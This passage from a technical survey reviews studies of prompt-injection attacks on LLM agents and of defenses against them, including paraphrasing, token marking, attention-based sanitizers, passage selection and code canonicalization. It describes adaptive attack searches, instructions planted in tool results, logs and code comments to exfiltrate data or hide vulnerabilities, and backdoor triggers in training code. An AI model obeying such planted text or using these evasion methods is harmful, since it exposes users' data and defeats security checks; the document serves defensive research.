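Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defenses, including paraphrasing, delimiters, warnings, detectors and extra training. They used 100 simulated cases in which an agent has just received a tool result with an instruction planted in it. Half of the instructions are to take a harmful action, and half are to look up private data and send it to the attacker. The attack success rate is the share of all 100 cases in which the agent does what the attacker wants.

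The agents ran on two small models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B. The attacker knew each defense, had the weights of every model involved, and used the gradient-guided search GCG to find a string to place next to the instruction. Finding one string took about 30 minutes on one data-center GPU. All eight defenses on Vicuna and the six that the researchers could apply to Llama each failed in more than half of the cases.

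The results for paraphrasing show what it removes and what it leaves:

| Agent | Plain instruction, no defense | Fixed string, paraphrased | Adaptive string, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 56% | 53% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9% | 8% | 54% |

The fixed string came from an attack on the undefended agent. After paraphrasing, attacks using the string succeeded about as often as a plain instruction does without a defense, so the paraphraser apparently removed the string's effect but left the instruction.

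The adaptive attack uses one string to make the agent obey the instruction and another to make the paraphraser copy out the first string and the instruction unchanged. Jain and colleagues had already forced a paraphraser to output a string of their choice, and Zhan and colleagues measured how often the complete attack works. The attack is possible because the paraphraser is a language model and, unlike a program that applies fixed rules, can follow instructions in the text it is supposed to reword.

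These figures are for an unusually powerful attacker, and the study didn't measure how the defenses affect ordinary tasks. Longer documents also made the search harder. In a small test on 16 AgentDojo cases, where the average input was almost four times as long, the adaptive attack succeeded in nine cases without a defense, seven with a warning in the prompt and five with a detector.

### Google's tests on Gemini

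In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) attacked Gemini 2.0 Flash, a large commercial model, without using its weights. In the scenario they used to compare defenses, the user asks Gemini to summarize a calendar invitation. The invitation contains text designed to make Gemini copy the user's passport number, which appears earlier in the conversation, into an event the attacker can read. The same text has to work in many conversations the attacker hasn't seen. The success rate is the share of these test conversations in which Gemini makes the function call the attacker wants, with the right passport number.

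The researchers used three kinds of search. In the actor-critic attack, one language model proposes texts and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini will take the desired action. Beam search appends random tokens to a plain instruction and keeps those that raise this probability. In tree search, a language model writes and refines candidates using only Gemini's visible output. The fixed attacks came from searches against the undefended model, and the adaptive ones from searches with the defense running:

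| Attack | No defense | Paraphrasing, fixed | Paraphrasing, adaptive | Marking, fixed | Marking, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic | 96.8% | 53.0% | 31.2% | 18.0% | 82.4% |
| Beam search | 98.6% | 17.6% | 4.8% | 13.0% | 64.8% |
| Tree search | 100% | 77.4% | 95.2% | 75.2% | 82.2% |

Marking did well against two of the fixed attacks but poorly against all the adaptive ones. Against paraphrasing, two of the adaptive searches did worse than the fixed attacks. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defenses give the search a noisy signal without making the model safer, as happened with gradients in many image defenses. An attacker can use whichever text works best, so the relevant figures are 95.2% for paraphrasing and 82.4% for marking. Paraphrasing did stop most attacks that relied on random tokens, but the tree search writes fluent instructions, which survive rewording.

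In AgentDojo, Nasr and colleagues also found a wide gap between fixed and adaptive attacks against spotlighting and against a defense that repeats the user's request after the document.

To measure the effect on ordinary work, Google had the older Gemini 1.5 summarize 1,000 spam emails under ten different prompts. Neither paraphrasing nor marking noticeably changed the summaries' quality scores from an automatic rater. However, a summary can still be good when its source has been reworded, and Shi and colleagues warn that paraphrasing may lose information from complicated texts. Paraphrasing also adds a delay, because the agent can't start until the paraphraser has finished.

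Google's version of marking inserts a special token every eight characters, which roughly doubles the number of tokens in the untrusted text. The researchers found that it works mainly by breaking words into unfamiliar tokens. They therefore expect it to work poorly in Chinese or Japanese, where a single character can have the meaning of a word.

The results also varied between models. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, paraphrasing cut the success of the fixed actor-critic attack from 97.6% to 1%, but on Gemini 2.0 the same type of attack still succeeded 53% of the time. The two tests used different scenarios, so the model may not be the only reason for the difference.

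Two defenses that don't change the document did much better. One adds a warning after the retrieved text not to reveal private information. Adaptive attacks beat it at most 10.8% of the time, but it could also prevent users from sharing information when they want to. The other is a classifier that compares the user's request with the action the agent is about to take and never sees the document. Adaptive attacks got past it at most 3.0% of the time. It can detect a mismatch when the user asks for a summary of an invitation and the agent tries to edit one. But if the user had asked the agent to forward some emails, the classifier might not flag forwarding them to the wrong person.

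### Removing instructions by obeying them

To detect instructions that an attacker has disguised, *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the document to a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with an order to follow any instructions in it, and has the model produce one token. It then checks the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly each token of the document influenced that output. If a group of neighboring tokens has a weight above a threshold, PISanitizer deletes the group and runs again, up to five times. The agent's own model receives the remaining text without the order to follow instructions.

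This design gives the attacker a dilemma, because the more effectively an instruction makes a model obey, the more attention it should attract and the more likely PISanitizer is to delete it.

Geng and colleagues tested PISanitizer and several rivals on long documents in six tasks, including answering questions, summarizing reports and completing code. DataFilter is a model trained to return a document without its injected instructions. PromptArmor asks GPT-4o to find and remove them, and PromptLocate uses a detector to find them. The attack figures below are averages over the six tasks, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target. The right-hand column gives accuracy without an attack on one task, which is to find the one of 30 paragraphs that matches a summary:

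| Defense | Attack success, stock phrases | Attack success, optimized string | Right paragraph found, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 94.7% | 100% |
| PromptArmor | 56.0% | 91.5% | 100% |
| DataFilter | 21.2% | 19.5% | 33% |
| PromptLocate | 1.3% | 3.2% | 27% |
| PISanitizer | 0.3% | 0.7% | 100% |

PromptLocate stopped nearly all the attacks, but it deleted so much harmless text that the model could rarely find the right paragraph. It also took more than ten minutes per document. DataFilter's figures come from a competitor's test on documents much longer than it was designed for, so they may understate its performance in normal use.

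PISanitizer removed less than one token on average from documents without an attack and left performance on all six tasks unchanged. It was less precise on documents that contained an attack. In code completion, the score was 0.42 without an attack and between 0.35 and 0.40 after PISanitizer cleaned attacked documents. Geng and colleagues suspect that it had deleted some of the surrounding code, to which this task is sensitive.

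The study also tested GPT-5, released in 2025. Without a defense, the stock phrases made it follow the injected instructions in 68% of the code-completion cases but in at most 13% of the cases in any other task. A model's resistance in one task therefore doesn't reliably predict its resistance in another. When PISanitizer processed the input first, none of these attacks succeeded.

Geng and colleagues also report that PISanitizer withstood their own strong adaptive attacks. An attacker might escape the dilemma, however, because the sanitizer and the agent can be different models. An instruction that GPT-5 understands and Llama 3.1 8B does not might attract little attention in the smaller model and still work on the larger one. Many image defenses passed their designers' adaptive tests but failed later ones, so tests by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

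Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, look for the effects of an instruction on a whole sequence of actions. Each time a tool returns a result, AgentSentry can rerun the agent under altered conditions to find out whether that result has taken control of the agent's behavior. If so, it removes the part of the context responsible and lets the agent continue, which is an advantage over detectors that stop the whole task. On AgentDojo, with three families of attack, no attack succeeded and the agents completed 74.55% of the users' tasks while under attack, at least 20.8 points more than with the strongest alternatives. Performance did not fall on tasks without an attack. But the results of Nasr and colleagues on the same test suite show that a near-zero attack success rate can mean little until someone has searched for attacks with the defense running.

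### Keeping only what is relevant

A defense can also select the passages that the user needs and ignore the question of which ones are malicious. Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, turn the question and each passage of a document into vectors of length 1, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. For a set of passages, let s be the cosine similarity between the question and the average of the passages, rescaled to length 1. Let V be the passages' mean squared distance from that average. MINE looks for the set with the highest score:

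```
score = −½ · log(1 − s²) − 0.4 · V
```

The first term rewards relevance. It is about 0.51 if s is 0.8, but only 0.05 if s is 0.3. The second term penalizes passages that have little in common with the rest. An instruction to write a shoe advertisement, planted in an article about architecture, scores badly on both terms. Trying every set would take too long, so MINE gives each passage a weight, adjusts the weights in small steps to raise the score, and keeps the passages with the highest weights. It keeps five from a short document and 40 from a long one.

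Phan and colleagues tested MINE on 694 questions, each with a short document and an expanded version of about 4,000 words. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, with the fixed figures averaged over five types of attack:

| Documents | Attack success, fixed | Attack success, adaptive | Correct answers, fixed | Correct answers, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.55% | 4.76% | 91.93% | 85.45% |
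| Long | 0.43% | 23.20% | 89.25% | 65.13% |

On short documents without an attack, MINE reduced accuracy only from 92.51% to 92.22%. The adaptive attacker knew the algorithm and its settings, and planted two instructions that matched the document's topic, one near the start and one near the end. MINE keeps more passages from long documents than from short ones, which probably helps such instructions get through.

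A detector trained on labeled attacks, INDIRECT-PIA, kept the same adaptive attack's success rate at 0% on both sets. But the model then answered only 6.20% of the questions correctly on short documents and 23.20% on long ones, because the detector had discarded the text needed to answer.

MINE is best suited to questions with specific answers, because a request to summarize a report gives it no narrow topic to select for. Phan and colleagues also note that MINE splits text at the ends of sentences, which may not isolate an instruction in code or tables.

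### Security logs

In some documents, the attacker's text is what the user needs to see. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) studied language models that help security staff read logs of network traffic. These logs record the web address a visitor requested, the browser name the visitor's software sent and any username the visitor tried. An attacker chooses all three, and they may contain the only evidence of the break-in. Deleting them would remove that evidence along with the planted instruction.

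The researchers generated artificial logs and planted four types of instruction in the malicious ones. GPT-4o-mini then had to label each log as harmless or malicious, summarize it, or recommend a response. An attack succeeded if the model hid or played down the intrusion. Each combination of attack, task and defense covered 120 malicious logs:

| Treatment of the log | Labeling | Summary | Recommendation | Average |
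|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 21% | 38% | 21% | 26.6% |
| Fields marked as data | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17.3% |
| Marked, with suspicious phrases removed | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13.2% |
| Marked, with answers limited to set choices | 12% | 16% | 8% | 11.8% |

The averages understate the problem because they include two attack types that succeeded at most 9% of the time even on plain logs: direct orders to ignore earlier instructions and orders made to look like encoded text. The other two types were attributed to a person in authority or imitated the structure of a log. Marking the fields and removing suspicious phrases reduced their average success rate from 50.5% to 22.5%.

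The most successful attack imitated the end of the log and added a verdict that the event was harmless. It worked 96% of the time when the model summarized plain logs. Marking the fields with opening and closing tags reduced this only to 75%, and also removing suspicious phrases reduced it to 27%.

All of these attacks were fixed in advance, and the assumed attacker knew that a language model would read the logs but not how the prompt was written. An attacker who knew the list of suspicious phrases could avoid them. Pandey and Bhujang included harmless logs in every test but report only attack success on the malicious ones, so the false alarm rate is unclear.

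### Rewriting the search query

An attacker's document can do no harm if the agent never retrieves it. Many systems use an embedding model to turn the query and every stored text into vectors, then return the few texts closest to the query. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, found that ordinary malicious documents never reached the top five in any of 11 collections. They then added a short trigger, typically ten tokens, which they chose by querying the embedding model repeatedly. A single malicious document with such a trigger reached the top five for nearly every query in most collections. Finding a trigger for one query cost as little as $0.21.

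Query paraphrasing rewords the user's query before the search, in the hope that the trigger will no longer match. In most collections, this reduced the malicious document's rate of appearing in the top five results by less than 10%. When the attacker optimized the trigger for several paraphrases at once, the rate returned to its original level. This is unsurprising because designers train embedding models to give similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning, so a good paraphrase barely changes the query's vector.

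Agents also reword queries without being asked, which provided a second test. Chang and colleagues put one malicious email into a real archive of company mail and had agents answer questions about it. A simple attack that copied the user's question into the email reached the top five results only 56% of the time in one GPT-4o task, while the optimized trigger did so almost every time.

The attacker needs a good idea of what the user will ask and which embedding model the system uses. A trigger prepared on one small model worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's. On OpenAI's model, moving the trigger from the start of the document to position 20 cut its success from 80% to nearly zero, so a defense that rearranges documents could defeat a fixed trigger. But a trigger optimized for the end of the document worked 60% of the time.

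### Why a fixed format helps

Putting text into a structured format does little to stop an attack if one of the fields accepts any sentence, because the attacker's sentence stays in the document with only a label and some punctuation added. Shi and colleagues attacked undefended Gemini 2.0 in six scenarios, with the malicious content either as plain text or inside JSON, a standard format of named fields. Averaged over the scenarios, the best of their three attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time with plain text and 91.6% with JSON.

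A format helps more when software enforces it, and enforcement has two parts. The first is preventing the attacker from forging the structure. If a log uses tags to show where a field ends, an attacker can write a closing tag inside the field and continue as though the text came from the system. A program can prevent this by escaping, which means replacing every character that has a special role in the format with a harmless code, such as `&lt;` for the opening angle bracket of a tag. The rule is exact, so no parser will mistake the escaped text for structure. Pandey and Bhujang recommend escaping log fields by default. However, a language model isn't a parser, and a sentence stating that the log has ended may still mislead it.

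The second part restricts what each field can contain. Suppose a calendar agent receives only a sender from a list of 200 contacts, a date within the next 365 days and a start time on the quarter hour. An attacker who controls all three fields can choose among 200 × 365 × 96 = 7,008,000 inputs, none of which contains a sentence. The designer can list every value of each field and test the agent on a large share of the combinations, much as Jones and colleagues tested every code sequence that typos could produce. The restriction also works if a language model extracts the values from free text. The attacker may trick that model into reporting the wrong date, but a program can reject anything that isn't a date.

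Restricting what the agent reads matters because an attacker's text can lead a model with restricted answers to pick the wrong one. In the log experiment, the strictest treatment limited the model's answers to set choices but let it read the attacker's text in full. False claims of authority still made it label 33% of malicious logs as harmless.

A fixed format cannot stop an attacker who plants false data instead of instructions. An invoice with the attacker's account number has the same form as a genuine one, so a canonicalizer would format both correctly, and a sanitizer that looks for instructions would find none. In one test, Chang and colleagues planted a single document containing misinformation, and Llama 2 7B gave the attacker's answer to 58% of the questions. To catch a false account number, software has to check it against a source the attacker doesn't control, such as the record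 of earlier payments to the supplier. A standard format makes that check easier because both numbers are written the same way.

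## Experiments with canonicalized code

When a developer asks a coding assistant for a new function, the assistant adds other parts of the project to its prompt, and any contributor may have chosen the names in that code. *XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed seven coding assistants and found that all of them gathered this context automatically and none let the developer view, limit or log it.

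### One renamed variable in GitHub Copilot

The attacker in *XOXO* is a contributor who can commit changes to a shared project. In the main demonstration, the project is a website built with Django, a Python framework, and it has a setting named `USE_RAW_QUERIES`. The attacker renames the setting `RAW_QUERIES`, which doesn't change what the program does. Another developer then asks GitHub Copilot to complete a feature that searches a database of questions. These are the important parts of what Copilot wrote before and after the renaming:

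```python
raw("... LIKE %s", [f"%{search_query}%"])    # original name
raw(f"... LIKE '%{search_query}%'")          # new name
```

The first version keeps the visitor's search text separate from the database command. The second pastes the text into the command, which allows SQL injection. Copilot consistently made this mistake across several sessions, even when the setting was in a different file. Štorek and colleagues reported the attack to GitHub, and their later tests suggested the company had fixed this case.

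The toy canonicalizer would not have stopped the attack, because it renames only local variables and the whole project shares this setting. A stronger canonicalizer could rename the setting throughout the project and translate the names in Copilot's reply back afterward. Copilot would receive something like `g0 = True` whichever name the attacker chose, but the name would no longer indicate what the setting was for.

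The researchers tested eight models on short Python problems to find out how widespread the problem is. Each prompt contained three solved problems as context and told the model to follow their style and naming. The attacker could rename functions, parameters and variables in the context. The search first tried single renamings and recorded the model's confidence in its output after each. If none caused an error, it combined the renamings that lowered confidence most. Claude's interface doesn't provide the output probabilities needed to measure confidence, so the researchers tried only single renamings on it, without guidance.

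The table shows how often attacks succeeded on the problems that each model solved correctly without an attack. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test whether code works, and an attack succeeds if the new code fails any test. CWEval also tests security, and there an attack succeeds only if the code still works but has a security flaw.

| Model | Bugs, HumanEval+ | Bugs, MBPP+ | Security flaws, CWEval |
|---|---|---|---|
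| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0% | 98.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.8% | 40.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 50.6% | 75.4% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 99.9% | 54.0% |

All these models are now old, and the security figures come from very few cases. The models' CWEval scores without an attack are all multiples of 4%, which implies 25 problems, so GPT-4.1's 50% is probably 6 out of 12.

Many of the effective names have no obvious connection to the errors they cause. In one case, the attacker renamed a parameter from `results` to `adapter_mode` in a function that writes text to a file. GPT-4.1 then had to write a check that a web address belongs to a given domain. Its check was correct with the original name in the context, but with the new name it compared only the ends of the addresses and would have accepted attackerswebsiteexample.com as part of example.com.

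This suggests that the attack partly exploits a general instability: almost any change to the prompt has some chance of causing an error. The search tried an average of between 75 and 233 prompts per problem to cause bugs in the two commercial models, and more than 4,000 to cause security flaws. Raising Qwen's sampling temperature from 0 to 1, which makes its output more random, increased attack success on HumanEval+ from 50.6% to 99.6%. Some of those errors would presumably have occurred without any renaming. A canonicalizer can't prevent them, but it can stop an attacker from trying hundreds of names and keeping the worst.

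Štorek and colleagues suggest that removing descriptive names could defend against the attack but might make the model's output much worse. They tested neither claim. Other researchers have measured the protection and the loss in output quality separately, mostly on other tasks.

### Recognizing a program's author

Wang and colleagues tested FastNorm, their approximate canonicalizer, on models that identify who wrote a program. The data consisted of 1,632 C++ files by 204 programmers, who had each solved the same eight programming contest problems. The models trained on solutions to seven problems and had to identify who wrote each solution to the eighth. The researchers repeated this with each problem held out in turn and averaged the results.

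One model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The other was an LSTM, a type of neural network that was common before today's language models. The attacker queries the model and searches for a series of changes that makes it name the wrong author. Of the attacker's 42 kinds of change, the seven that FastNorm doesn't cover rename functions and variables or move a function's code to the place that calls it. The table shows how often each model named the right author:

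| Model | No attack | 35 covered changes | All 42 changes | 7 uncovered changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 88.4% | 21.1% | 0.9% | 21.1% |
| LSTM, adversarial training | 76.7% | 30.8% | 25.1% | 26.2% |
| LSTM with FastNorm | 78.7% | 73.7% | 71.5% | 49.9% |
| Random forest | 90.4% | 13.2% | 0.8% | 10.2% |
| Random forest with FastNorm | 76.1% | 72.3% | 70.2% | 37.3% |

The adaptive attack, which uses only seven changes, starts from the program's normal form and makes only changes that FastNorm leaves in place. An attacker with all 42 changes could do the same, so the LSTM's robust accuracy against all 42 can't be higher than 49.9%. The search with 42 changes found fewer successful attacks because much of it went to changes that FastNorm then undid, so a designer who had run only that test would have reported a robust accuracy of 71.5%.

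Even 49.9% is far above the 0.9% of the undefended LSTM. FastNorm reduced the LSTM's accuracy on unaltered files by 9.7 points, so whether it is worth using depends on how common attacks are. If a share q of the files come from attackers who use the best attack in the table, the two systems are equally accurate when

```
88.4 · (1 − q) + 0.9 · q  =  78.7 · (1 − q) + 49.9 · q
```

This gives q ≈ 0.17, so FastNorm lowers overall accuracy if fewer than about 17% of the files come from attackers. A defender may still want it if errors caused by attackers do more harm than ordinary ones.

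FastNorm also did much better than adversarial training, but the comparison partly reflects computing time. Normalizing all the files took less than 12 hours, while adversarial training took more than 20 days, even though the researchers had weakened the attack used in training by cutting its search depth from 25 steps to 5. The adversarially trained LSTM was correct about 60% of the time against the weakened attack but only 25.1% of the time against the full one.

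Authorship attribution is a hard test for a canonicalizer because canonicalization removes the style a model uses to identify the author. Tasks that depend on what a program does should lose less accuracy. On the other hand, contest solutions are short, single-file programs, and FastNorm's rules would be harder to apply safely in a large project.

### Removing comments before a vulnerability scan

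Some companies have a language model scan new code for vulnerabilities before it becomes part of their software. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, studied an attacker who wants vulnerable code to pass such a scan without repairing it. They collected 5,000 vulnerable functions in C and C++ and hid attack strings in five places:

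- the name of a variable or other identifier
- a comment
- a block between `#ifdef DEBUG_MODE` and `#endif`, which the compiler skips unless someone has turned debugging on
- the name of a macro, a kind of abbreviation, that the program never uses
- a branch that starts with `if (0)` and so never runs

The researchers found the strings with GCG, the gradient-guided search used for jailbreaks, on a model with 14 billion parameters. They used only ten functions to find each string, then inserted it unchanged into all the others and showed them to different models. The table shows the share of initially detected vulnerabilities that each attack hid from the model:

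| Detector | Identifier | Comment | `#ifdef` block | Macro | Dead branch | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 26.9% | 91.5% | 98.8% | 85.8% | 63.2% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7% | 64.5% | 99.0% | 96.3% | 59.8% | 99.7% |
| CodeAstra | 4.7% | 78.6% | 42.6% | 75.5% | 72.1% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | 31.1% | 65.5% | 71.6% | 42.4% | 19.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 10.6% | 18.3% | 28.1% | 21.6% | 17.6% | 44.0% |

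GPT-5-mini, released in August 2025, is the newest of these models and resisted the attacks much better than the rest. It also flagged 54.4% of 500 harmless functions, compared with 36.2% for GPT-4o. These false alarms alone don't explain its resistance. A detector that flagged everything would resist every attack, but CodeAstra flagged 70.0% of the harmless functions and still lost 95.0% of its detections.

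GPT-5-mini might do worse against strings optimized against it. When Sun and colleagues optimized a string directly on CodeAstra, the identifier attack's success rate rose from 4.7% to 85.4%. They couldn't do this for GPT-5-mini because its weights are not public.

As a defense, they deleted all comments and preprocessor lines (those beginning with `#`) before the scan. This reduced attack success to zero for comments, `#ifdef` blocks and macros on the three models they report results for. They did not optimize new strings against this defense, but for comments this was unnecessary because no string in a deleted comment can reach the model. This holds as long as the sanitizer and the compiler agree on what a comment is. Deleting comments also stops a simpler attack that needs no search and places a fake "benign" verdict in a comment, using the scanner's own output format. Without the defense,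 this attack succeeded 55% to 99% of the time.

The defense did nothing against new identifiers or dead branches, so an attacker who knows about it can use either one. Dead branches with strings optimized on CodeAstra hid 97.5% of the vulnerabilities.

Deleting comments and preprocessor lines also changed the models' answers on functions that nobody had attacked:

| Detector | Vulnerable functions detected, of 5,000 | Harmless functions flagged, of 500 |
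|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1,121 → 1,179 | 55 → 48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,552 → 1,685 | 84 → 90 |
| CodeAstra | 3,454 → 3,457 | 350 → 317 |

Sun and colleagues regard these shifts as a drawback because they make the detector's behavior less predictable. But Qwen and CodeAstra improved on both measures, and Llama found 133 more vulnerabilities with six more false alarms, so the detectors didn't need the comments in this test.

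Deleting preprocessor lines is riskier in general, because these lines can affect what a program does. For example, a `#define` line may set the size of a buffer, and without it a model might be unable to detect that the program writes past the buffer's end. It is safer to run the preprocessor, which replaces each macro with its definition and drops the blocks the compiler would skip. But this requires the project's other files and settings, which a scanner that is given only one function doesn't have.

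A canonicalizer could also handle the two remaining attacks. Numbering the identifiers that a function defines would erase the attacker's names, and compilers already delete branches under `if (0)`. Sun and colleagues tested neither step. An attacker could respond with opaque predicates, which are conditions whose outcomes are harder to determine.

A version of SmoothLLM renames up to two identifiers at random in each of five copies of a function. In tests, this lowered the success rate of identifier attacks optimized on each model only from 85.4% to 82.7% for CodeAstra and from 43.5% to 34.6% for Llama. In a function with many identifiers, two random renamings will usually miss the one the attacker chose, whereas a canonicalizer would replace every identifier.

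They also trained Llama on attacked examples, then searched for new strings that worked against the retrained model. The success rate of comment attacks fell from 42.0% to 0.2%, but that of identifier attacks rose from 43.5% to 89.6%, even though the training examples had included attacks through all five carriers, including identifiers. A canonicalizer avoids this problem for the changes it covers exactly, because those changes never reach the model.

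### What it costs to remove names

Names often show what code is for, and models depend on them heavily. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) gave models Python classes with and without meaningful names. GPT-4o recognized the game Minesweeper from a class that implements it. After the researchers replaced the names, it described line by line how the code updated a grid and never mentioned a game.

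They tested four models on two tasks. In the first, the models summarized a class, and GPT-4o scored the summaries from 0 to 100. In the second, the models predicted the output of a test on the class, which depends only on what the code does. For the second task, the new names were neutral placeholders such as `var1` and `method1`:

| Model | Summary score, original names | Summary score, names replaced | Outputs predicted, original names | Outputs predicted, placeholders |
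|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 76.6% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 92.6% | 86.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 90.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 81.1% | 83.4% |

Canonicalization lowered scores most for summaries. Scores changed much less for solutions to programming contests, by between −5.6 and +0.7 points. Contest programmers tend to use names like `a` and `n`, so canonicalization removed little information.

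More surprisingly, three of the models got worse at predicting outputs. The test used only 37 classes, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, but the same three models also got worse on 96 contest programs. Memorization may explain some of the loss. Le and colleagues gave the programs new inputs that should have produced new outputs. GPT-4o gave the old output from the published test 13 times on contest programs with their original names, but only twice when the names were misleading. Familiar names seem to help a model recall answers it has seen before. A model has no such answers to recall for new code, so removing names may reduce accuracy less there than these benchmarks suggest.

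The choice of placeholder also affects accuracy. Le and colleagues tried names made of long runs of nearly identical characters. On the contest programs, all four models predicted fewer outputs correctly with these names than with ordinary placeholders. Llama 4 Maverick fell from 80.2% with the original names to 65.3% with placeholders and 56.4% with the look-alike names. Either scheme would produce a valid normal form, but a designer should choose names that are easy to tell apart.

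To decide whether to canonicalize names, a designer needs to compare this cost with the harm an attacker's names can do. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) measured both on the same programs. They gave four models the beginning of a function and asked them to complete it. The functions had their original names, placeholders, or names taken from an unrelated program. The table shows how often the completed function passed its tests:

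| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Names from another program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.9% | 65.4% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.2% | 58.3% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2% | 89.4% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.2% | 83.9% | 73.2% |

If a canonicalizer replaced all these names, a model would get the results in the middle column whatever names an attacker chose. Placeholders lowered scores by at most 4.3 points, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better with them. The wrong names lowered scores by between 11 and 29 points, even though the researchers picked them at random. An attacker who searched for the most harmful names would presumably lower scores further.

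The errors often matched the meaning of the new names. One function began to compute the average distance of a list of numbers from their mean. When the function had new names such as `even_odd_count`, GPT-3.5 Turbo ignored the existing calculation and wrote code to count even and odd numbers.

How much renaming reduces accuracy depends on the task. When the models had to judge whether a description matched a piece of code, placeholders reduced accuracy by 5 to 11 points and the wrong names by 17 to 23. In another test, three models had to work out the type of a variable, such as a number or a list, from code that was sufficient to determine it. Changing that variable's name changed accuracy by at most about three points, and no difference from the original names was statistically significant. A canonicalizer for a task like this could remove such names with almost no loss of accuracy.

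Shen and colleagues also told the models that someone might have altered the names and asked them to substitute neutral ones before answering. This improved summaries of code with misleading names. But GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 still did worse than when a program had replaced the names in advance, which suggests that a model can't fully disregard a misleading name once it has read it.

Training on code with placeholders can recover some of the performance lost to canonicalization, which supports Wang and colleagues' decision to train their models on normal forms. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, CodeT5, a small model, scored 22.6 on a measure of how closely its summaries matched human ones. Placeholders reduced its score to 16.8, and further training on code with placeholders raised it to 19.2. The two other small models also recovered between a third and a half of their losses.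 Shen and colleagues did not retrain any large models.

Renaming only local variables, as the toy canonicalizer does, can reduce the harm to the model's performance, but it also gives less protection. In a test that changed one name at a time, replacing a function's name harmed summaries more than replacing a parameter or a local variable. The names that help the model most are probably also the ones attackers most want to control. In one *XOXO* case, renaming a function in the context from `get_welcome_message` to `configuredtargets` was alone enough to make GPT-4.1 leave out a security check.

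### Language models as normalizers

A language model could rewrite code in a standard style without anyone having to list the changes an attacker might make. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this against backdoors in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*. A backdoor attacker publishes code that later becomes part of a model's training data. The model learns from this code to misbehave whenever its input contains a certain trigger, for example by reporting that defective code is fine. Rewriting the input stops the attack only if it removes the trigger.

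Some triggers add something to the code, such as an odd fragment in a variable's name or a branch that never runs. Ye and colleagues designed triggers that only replace a common way of writing something with a rare one, such as a `for` loop with its stopping condition outside its usual place.

The first experiment tested fixed rules on CodeBERT, a small model from 2020, after 5% of its training data had been poisoned with a rare coding style as the trigger. Without a defense, the attack succeeded 89.1% of the time. A rule that converted the trigger into another style of the same type reduced this to 7.2%. A rule for a different aspect of style left it at 89.0%, as expected, since that rule didn't cover the trigger.

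When the rule converted other styles *into* the trigger, attack success rose to 99.2%. That figure needs some caution, because the model's ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. If the rule had rewritten every program, all of them would have contained the trigger and accuracy should have collapsed. Still, canonicalizing the inputs of a model that someone else trained is a real risk, because the normal form might be a trigger. Using the most common style as the normal form makes this less likely, since backdoor attackers prefer rare styles.

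Ye and colleagues then had ten language models rewrite poisoned code in a standard style. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and all are now old. The table shows how often the rewriting destroyed the trigger:

| Trigger | Worst model | Average | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment added to a name | 78.0% | 95.1% | 99.0% |
| Names optimized to avoid detection | 92.0% | 97.4% | 100% |
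| Dead code | 93.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Rare style | 48.2% | 63.5% | 76.7% |

The models removed strange names and useless code almost every time, without hand-written rules. They were much less reliable with rare styles, probably because unusual but correct code doesn't seem to need fixing. Larger models did not consistently do better. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters destroyed 71.0% of the rare-style triggers, while the 72-billion-parameter version destroyed 66.2%.

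Removing part of a trigger may not stop an attack. In one experiment, CodeBERT learned a trigger that combined two rare coding styles, and the attack succeeded 81.3% of the time on average. It succeeded 79.6% of the time with only one of the styles present and 26.5% of the time with only the other. A normalizer that removed only the weaker style would therefore have lowered the success rate by less than two percentage points.

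These figures also don't measure whether the rewritten programs still worked. A correct rule for renaming variables never changes what a program does, but a language model can introduce a bug when rewriting code. The model also reads any instructions in the code's comments, so attackers could manipulate it as they have manipulated some paraphrasers.

The attackers in this test had not prepared for a language model that rewrites code. An attacker who expected this defense could run many rare styles through a similar model before poisoning any data, and keep the ones that most often survive rewriting. The averages in the table therefore probably overstate how well the defense works.

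## Evidence from normalizers in real use

Engineers put normalizers in front of network monitors, virus scanners and web servers long before anyone put them in front of language models. Those older systems faced real viruses and intruders, and their problems have started to reappear in AI products.

### Network traffic

An intrusion detection system checks the packets entering a network for known attacks. To recognize an attack, it has to reconstruct the same data as the computer that receives the packets. *Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) describes how an attacker can make the two reconstructions differ.

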